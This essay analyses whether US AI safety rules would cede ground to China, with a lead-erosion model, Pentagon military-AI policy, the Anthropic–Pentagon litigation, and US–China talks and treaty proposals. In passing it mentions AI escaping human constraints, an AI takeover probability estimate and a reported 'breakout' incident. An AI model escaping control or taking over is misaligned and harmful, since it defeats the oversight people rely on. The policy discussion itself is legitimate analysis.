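tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that anyone considering pacing should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. If American developers slowed down, some of that second part would slow down too.

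A simple model can show how much this matters. It is an original simplification, and none of the groups cited here proposed it. It needs three numbers:

- *L* is the leader's lead in months.
- *s* is the share of its normal speed that the leader gives up. At *s* = 0.1, it makes 0.9 months of progress each month.
- *d* is the share of that slowdown that passes to the follower. At *d* = 0.5, a 10% slowdown in the United States slows China by 5%.

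Assume that both countries progress at the same speed without the rule, so that the lead is steady. Under the rule, the leader loses *s* months of progress each month and the follower loses *ds*. The lead shrinks by the difference, *s*(1 − *d*), and so lasts

*L* / (*s*(1 − *d*)) months.

The AI Futures Project's estimates imply a value for *d*. The middle of its range for the lead is six months, and a halt means *s* = 1. If China then needs 12 months to catch up, 6 / (1 − *d*) = 12, so *d* = 0.5. With the same 12 months, a four-month lead would imply *d* = 0.67 and an eight-month lead would imply *d* = 0.33.

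The table keeps *d* at 0.5 and shows how many months different leads would last.

| Lead at the start | 10% slowdown | 50% slowdown | Complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 months | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 months | 120 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 months | 160 | 32 | 16 |
| 12 months | 240 | 48 | 24 |

With a six-month lead, the United States could slow down by 10% for ten years before China caught up, or by half for two years. The time available is proportional to the lead, so the difference between the low and high estimates of the lead matters a great deal for a halt and hardly at all for a 10% slowdown. The value of *d* matters about as much, since every figure in the table would be half as large if none of the American slowdown passed to China.

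The model also helps to compare the proposals. Suppose a company now uses half of its compute to develop new models. Under the AI Futures Project's compute shares, it would have 5% left for development, and the group assumes that published safety research would contribute the equivalent of another 5%. Effective development compute would therefore fall by four-fifths, from 50% to 10%. If progress slowed by the same proportion, a six-month lead would last 15 months. Progress would probably slow by less, because researchers would choose their experiments more carefully.

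The effect of the age limit depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the newest models make researchers twice as fast as they would be without AI, and nine-month-old models make them 1.5 times as fast. The rule then slows research by 25%, and a six-month lead lasts four years. If the newest models make researchers ten times as fast and the nine-month-old ones three times, the slowdown is 70% and the lead lasts 17 months.

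A nine-month limit could also leave American researchers using worse AI than Chinese researchers, even if China copied nothing. If China is six months behind, its newest models are about as capable as American models were six months ago, while American researchers could use only models at least nine months old. The Americans would still have more compute, but a government worried about the race might prefer an age limit shorter than the lead.

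The effect of Amodei's waiting period is easier to count in generations of models. If all progress stopped during a 60-day wait and China gained half of that time on the United States, the US would lose about one month of its lead per generation. A six-month lead would last six generations. It would last four with a 90-day wait and about 26 with Anthropic's 14 days. These figures are pessimistic because staff can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

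### The limits of the model

If American companies halted tomorrow, Chinese developers would probably not slow down at once, because they could keep learning from existing American models and methods. They would run short of things to copy only as they caught up. So *d* would start low and rise, and the lead would shrink faster in the early months than the formula predicts. Some American help might not slow at all, since smuggled chips are useful whether or not American laboratories are training new models.

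Better security would also give the United States more room to slow down. When *d* = 0.5, half of China's speed depends on American progress. If the United States could block all copying and China found no substitute, Chinese developers would progress at half speed, and the United States could slow down by up to 50% without losing any of its lead. Blocking half of the copying would allow a slowdown of about a third. These results are optimistic, because some methods would leak anyway and Chinese companies would put more effort into their own research. But they show why a government that wants to pace its own developers should try to stop distillation and theft first.

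Export controls could similarly provide more time, and Amodei asks for tighter ones alongside pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's reply to the China objection and agrees with all of it: the United States has other ways to slow China down, it has to weigh the race against safety, and its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. On most estimates, the lead is large enough for a short waiting period, but it is less clearly large enough for a rule that could block training indefinitely.

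The formula also makes a more basic assumption, that the lead would stay the same without a rule. If AI begins to improve itself, the country with more compute may pull further ahead every month, and it would also lose that extra growth if a rule slowed it down. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop will probably become automatic first, and it is the fastest because it only requires training new models, while building chip factories takes much longer. A leader could therefore pull away using the chips it already has, before a follower had time to add many more.

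Faster research also makes fixed waits use up the lead sooner. If a 60-day wait per generation shortens the lead by one month, six generations shorten it by six months. That takes seven years if each model otherwise takes a year to build, two and a half years if each takes three months, and 18 months if each takes one month.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start such pacing today. Pacing now uses up months of the government's lead that might be more valuable later, but it also gives the government practice, and a government that plans to wait may never act.

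The group responds to the worry about losing too much of the lead by saying that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This is a sensible safeguard, but it greatly shortens the possible halt. Suppose the United States halts with a six-month lead, needs three months to get back to full speed, and might be wrong about the gap by two months. At *d* = 0.5, it loses another month and a half of lead while restarting. To be safe, it has to restart when it believes it is still three and a half months ahead. It can therefore give up only two and a half months of lead before restarting, which allows a halt of five months instead of 12. Measuring Chinese models more accurately would allow a longer halt.

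### What a lead is worth

A lead matters most if the first country to build self-improving AI gains a permanent advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen. A country whose AI far surpassed human intelligence might be able to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack. In 2024 a congressional commission on China was worried enough to recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI.

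There are several reasons to doubt this account. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI. Other analysts they cite expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. New ideas also have to pass through procurement and production before they change the balance of power. A country with an eight-month lead would have to design, build and deploy its new weapons in about that time. This would be very hard if the country needed new factories, but might be possible if software alone could give it a decisive advantage, for instance by disabling a rival's computer networks.

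The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a broader case against racing in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that governments that drop safety rules to stay ahead give up lasting protection for a temporary gain, because AI capabilities spread quickly. As evidence, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Judging by Stanford's 2.7%, the gap was still about as small a year later.

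Abiri's figures show that the United States has not been able to turn its early start into a growing lead on benchmarks. They are less useful against someone who expects a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. A lead of a few months might be decisive if the takeoff happened during those months, even if it would otherwise be worthless. The percentages also don't show the differences between fields. China seems furthest behind in hacking, which is one of the fields that matter most to national security.

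In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Scott Alexander pointed out that the countries that pioneered electricity, cars and computers did not come to rule the world, because others soon had the same technology. On this view, getting AI a few months later would be a modest loss. Alexander made an exception for an AI takeoff so fast that no one could catch the leader. But anyone who expects such a takeoff should also be very worried about whether people can control the AI, since there would be little time to correct mistakes.

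A supporter of racing could reply that AI will improve explosively and still be easy to control, but the claim about control needs a separate argument. Rendall and colleagues add that a race for dominance could lead to war, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might act before that happens. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence.

A lead is still worth having, even for those who want to slow down. The AI Futures Project calls it breathing room, and the Institute for Progress wants to extend it to give the government more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated research. A lead may also help in diplomacy. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the United States could agree on a safety protocol with China only because America was ahead.

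How much of the lead to spend depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, so two people who agree on the size of the lead and how fast a rule would spend it can still disagree about the rule. In an example from the AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and a ceiling on risk lowers this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead. On those numbers, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be exactly as bad as an AI takeover should support the ceiling unless it makes a Chinese victory more than about 35 percentage points more likely. If they instead believed that the ceiling would lower the chance of a takeover from 4% to 2%, they should reject it if it made a Chinese victory more than two points more likely.

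## Rules on military use

An army that loses its lead because of a safety rule may face a better-equipped enemy, while a software company in the same position may lose customers. In military use, the rival is the adversary that the system is meant to fight. Critics of a military rule therefore worry about what each side could do in a single battle as well as how many months the rule would delay development.

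Secrecy also makes a rival's restraint harder to check. Both countries hide their weapons from each other, and autonomy is largely a matter of software. A drone that fires only with an operator's approval can look exactly like one that needs no approval, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update.

Rival armies share no customer, so nobody can impose the same conditions on both. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. Governments write most of the rules for their own forces and can often waive the ones they find inconvenient.

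Human control can cause delays of seconds instead of months. Suppose 50 drones will reach a ship in 60 seconds, and the ship's gun can destroy one drone per second. If a sailor needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the gun can fire only six times, at least 44 drones get through, and the ship is lost. If the sailor instead approves the defence against the whole swarm at once, a human is still in control, and the gun has 50 seconds left, enough to destroy every drone.

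### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He told senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model does what its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and the sentence comes just after a passage on adoption rates, so he may partly have meant agreement between offices. If he meant it in the usual sense, he was telling the department to field models that might not behave as intended. He gave no evidence for his ranking of the two risks, and the memorandum does not mention China or any other rival.

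Hegseth wanted troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, likewise said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A Department of the Navy strategy would also "push risk determinations to the lowest level".

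The argument for faster adoption is good because a country can lead in AI research and still have worse AI in its army. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, but American troops get them a year after release and Chinese troops get theirs after three months. Chinese troops then have models equivalent to American ones released nine months ago, while American troops have models released 12 months ago. If the Pentagon cuts its delay to one month, its troops go from three months behind to eight months ahead. Few rules on developers would affect the military balance that much.

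But the Pentagon could save much of that time without reducing testing. Slow contracts and refusals to share data do nothing for safety, and fixing these problems would leave more time for tests within the same deadline. Hegseth's list does not distinguish these delays from those that help catch faults.

### What an unreliable weapon costs its owner

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen. The Patriot was highly automated, and its crews had little time to check whether it had identified a target correctly. Commanders may also switch off a weapon they don't trust, and then they gain nothing from having fielded it early.

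Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, put a similar case to Hegseth in June. He warned that hastily revising the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what the department would do to reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force.

How much testing is worthwhile depends partly on when the fighting starts and how long it lasts. Suppose an army can field a weapon today that succeeds in 60% of its missions, or spend three months on tests and repairs that raise the figure to 80%. If a war starts today and lasts six months, fielding the untested weapon is better, because six months at 60% produces more successful missions than three months at 80%. The two choices are equal in a 12-month war, and testing is better in a longer one. If the war starts more than three months from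 now, testing is better however long the war lasts.

The example understates the danger of an untested weapon, since it counts a failure as a wasted mission and not as an attack on friendly troops. But it also omits a benefit of early use, because an army can repair a weapon while using it, and Hegseth expects early failures to speed up learning. He also told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which favours speed even when there is time to test.

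### Limits the Pentagon set for itself

The United States has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, without any matching promise from China or Russia. The current version, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

According to a Department of War release, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and each weapon system must have been shown to work reliably under realistic conditions. People who use these weapons must follow the law of war. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that some weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

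The Pentagon adopted these limits mainly for its own benefit. The original directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was meant to prevent failures that include enemy jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Such failures could lead to an "unintended engagement", in which a weapon hits people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack. An army has reason to avoid that whether or not its enemy does.

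The limits are also fairly loose. An official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new restrictions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks can skip the review if a human operator supervises them. This exemption solves most of the problem in the drone example.

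The directive is therefore good evidence that a military will accept testing and some human control without rivals doing the same. It provides little evidence about whether a military would unilaterally give up a useful class of weapon, because the Pentagon did not give one up in the directive.

These limits may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending that summer when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. CSIS wants the definitions to cover the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it. Otherwise, software could choose the targets while a person approves them at the end with little chance to check.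 Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators are working on their own rules.

### Anthropic's two limits

The most public fight over limits on military use of AI in 2026 was between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

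In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

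The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement carried by WFMD that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have blocked nothing the Pentagon planned to do at the time. But Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to depend on that call during a battle. Michael was also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

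On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

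Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael had also written to Anthropic the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but said that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

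On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind it is broader and, in the majority's view, requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch Claude off remotely, but noted that it shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon needs new versions. Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, not a contractor that is open about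 its restrictions.

The majority's point about new versions also counts against the Pentagon's hurry, because the department has less time to find out what the supplier has changed if it replaces its models within 30 days of each release. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, which protects against any supplier, even a cooperative one.

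Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it. For now, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects its other government work.

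### Which limits a rival could exploit

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits would help China. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans almost certainly would not, because watching Americans does not help a military shoot down missiles or find enemy submarines. Mass surveillance might help catch Chinese spies, but investigators can watch particular suspects instead, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

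The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is different because an enemy could take advantage of it. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its operator, which the enemy can jam, but an autonomous drone can keep operating without one. If Chinese drones could do this and American ones could not, the United States might lose a battle as a result. That is a reason to develop and test such weapons, but a weaker reason to use Claude in them before it works. Amodei's objection was based on how reliable the model was at the time.

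| Limit | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of citizens | Almost nothing |
| A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Very little, since a launch by mistake could destroy both countries |
| Realistic tests before fielding | A few months, partly or wholly offset by fewer failures |
| One human approval for a whole engagement | Seconds, and more where the enemy can jam the link |
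| Human approval for every shot | Possibly a decisive advantage in fast attacks |
| No autonomous weapons of any kind | The same, plus an advantage wherever jamming works |

The race objection is therefore strong only against the last two limits in the table, and in some battles against the one above them. Directive 3000.09 imposes neither of the last two. A supplier's veto over operations would be a problem even if no foreign rival had comparable AI, because it could disrupt an operation.

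### What happened after the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. He kept research on defences such as vaccines and asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspections.

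The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, worked on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to understand its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

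In this case, the rival signed a treaty, broke it on a huge scale and largely concealed the breach for some 15 years, which is a very clear failure of reciprocity. Anyone who relies on a Chinese promise about secret military AI should allow for something similar.

Yet the United States seems to have lost little. The Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons, and there is no good evidence that such weapons decided a war or a crisis. In 1969, American officials had doubted the military value of these weapons, which act slowly and can be carried the wrong way by the wind. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, had argued that germ weapons were most useful to countries too poor for nuclear ones, so a nuclear power had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing germ weapons.

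Most of the people known to have died because of the Soviet biological weapons programme were Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living or working downwind.

The risk of American restraint is easy to underestimate because the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war. In a war, American soldiers might have faced germs resistant to their antibiotics. An American arsenal would not have cured them, although a larger research programme might have given some warning of what to expect. Restraint also failed to reassure the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme until he visited their old sites in 1991.

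Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons carried little risk because the weapons added little to what the country already had and another weapon could deter their use. Human control of nuclear launches meets the first condition, since handing the decision to a machine would add little to deterrence. Autonomous drones may well meet neither, since they could be useful in ordinary battles every day and a threat of nuclear retaliation against an enemy for using better drones would not be credible. The biological weapons case is therefore a good argument for giving up AI weapons that are dangerous and of little use, but a poor one for giving up those that win battles.

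### Diplomacy on military AI

Countries have come closest to reciprocity on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, before China had said the same. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statements are not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. The statements also don't cover AI that might analyse a warning of attack and influence a president's decision. But each side has its own reasons to keep the promise, so it depends less on inspections than a promise about drones would.

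Broader efforts have gone less well. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its non-binding declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it. Ruben Brekelmans, the defence minister of the Netherlands, raised the race objection even though his government supports the limits. He described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

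Treaty talks have also moved slowly. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

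*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The instrument has no settled content or legal status, though it could still become a binding protocol. Even its subject is in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. China, for example, has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Since the convention works by consensus, any member can block the next step.

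## Whether rivals can be brought to restraint without market pressure

Even where there are no sales to regulate, China might restrain its developers out of self-interest, under an agreement with the United States, or because an American rule makes it worthwhile for China to follow.

### What China already requires

China regulates AI products closely. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, describes China's controls as among the tightest of any nation. He is a former chief executive of the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. He cites rules to protect children, restrictions on deepfakes, and a court ruling that companies cannot replace workers with AI, but none of these limits how a laboratory builds its next model.

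The main Chinese rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Companies that offer such a service to the public in China must use training data from lawful sources. If the service could sway public opinion, they must also complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. But Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The measures therefore don't cover a laboratory in Hangzhou that uses an unreleased model only to run experiments.

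China regulates training, mainly to control what models learn. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, including political material the government bans. The standard sets no limit on compute or on how capable a model may become.

Some Chinese developers have promised more. The Institute for Progress points out that American and Chinese companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they set themselves. The promise covers training, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic's dropped pledge shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise.

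### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Chinese officials spoke more strongly about controlling AI in autumn 2026. In September, according to Hyams, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin argued that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for more control. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover training and perhaps internal use, neither of which the 2023 measures regulate.

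The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

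There are good reasons for scepticism. Neither an announcement of future standards nor a journal essay binds anyone. A country that is behind also has an obvious motive for recommending caution to the country that is ahead. Chen's stated worry was the party's hold on power, and Beijing could address much of that worry by censoring chatbots more strictly, without restricting automated research.

However, Beijing has accepted large commercial losses to keep control before. It stopped Ant Group's record share sale in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, and banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects the next year. The Communist Party already worries about what chatbots tell people, and it should worry more about a model that its own developer cannot control. China therefore seems fairly likely to impose some containment rules for its own reasons.

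China is less likely to slow its AI development unilaterally, since that would make it harder to catch up. Its self-interest is therefore only a limited answer to the race objection, because the measures China is most likely to adopt unprompted are those that burden developers least, and the objection to those was already weak.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Chinese and US officials had just held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that during the visit the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. They would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces,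 according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House said the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

The incident channel is a kind of hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

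A government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident. American state law would have let OpenAI keep its July breakout secret, for example, in which case Washington might have had no warning to send. The hotline would work better if both countries first required developers to report serious incidents to their own governments. These requirements impose little burden, so they are a good early subject for the talks.

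The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Neither government accepted limits on training, internal use or the speed of development, or agreed to inspections. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

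On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models "before their release", a phrase that leaves out models that developers only use in-house. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military decisions, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

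Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

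The talks have therefore given each country a way to warn the other, but neither has agreed to match the other on any rule that would slow a developer. The Institute for Progress wants to use the talks to prepare for such a rule. It suggests that the two governments write common guidelines on the risks of automated research and discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether the other country's inspectors or a third party should use them. Neither government would have to promise a slowdown in advance.

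### A treaty to limit training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes much further. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligent AI until developers can make it safe, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction.

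The treaty would divide training runs by the total compute they use:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no one could legally repeat even that run. People could keep using existing models.

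To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. It would combine company reports, supply-chain records, intelligence, measurements of power use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips inside the facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report from the chips themselves.

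The chip limit helps enforce the training limit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, about half its theoretical maximum at a common level of precision. Sixteen H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would take four years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat could therefore complete a small run that should have been monitored, but would need many hidden clusters working together to complete a banned run in a reasonable time.

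Limits on compute weaken as training methods improve. The Institute for Progress says that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, in two years a run at the treaty's limit would match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs. At the slower historical rate of a doubling every eight months, this would take about four and a half years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify.

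The research ban would be the treaty's main limit on automated AI research, since the treaty does not otherwise stop a laboratory from using the models it has. Inspectors would also find this ban the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm with far fewer chips than the thousands that a large training run needs.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would lose its technological lead, give up some useful AI, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and propose building up to the treaty in stages. Someone who opposes safety rules because they want to keep the American lead would probably oppose this treaty too, even though it would bind China equally.

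China's signature would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the treaty elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is longer than the roughly six months they expect the United States to gain by stopping alone, but much shorter than decades.

A treaty could also make a later race more dangerous. The AI Futures Project worries that countries would stockpile chips they could not use for training. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch them all to AI development at once, and capabilities might improve very quickly. The group therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in an earlier scenario, *AI 2040*, so that neither side could gain from a collapse.

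### Rules that respond to what China does

A conditional rule would need no treaty. In the AI Futures Project's version, the United States would first set a ceiling on risk that it could meet alone, assuming that China regulates too little. The United States would respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and could relax the ceiling if China accelerated. The group thinks China might follow because it also wants development to be safe, and the two countries' rules would then form an international regime.

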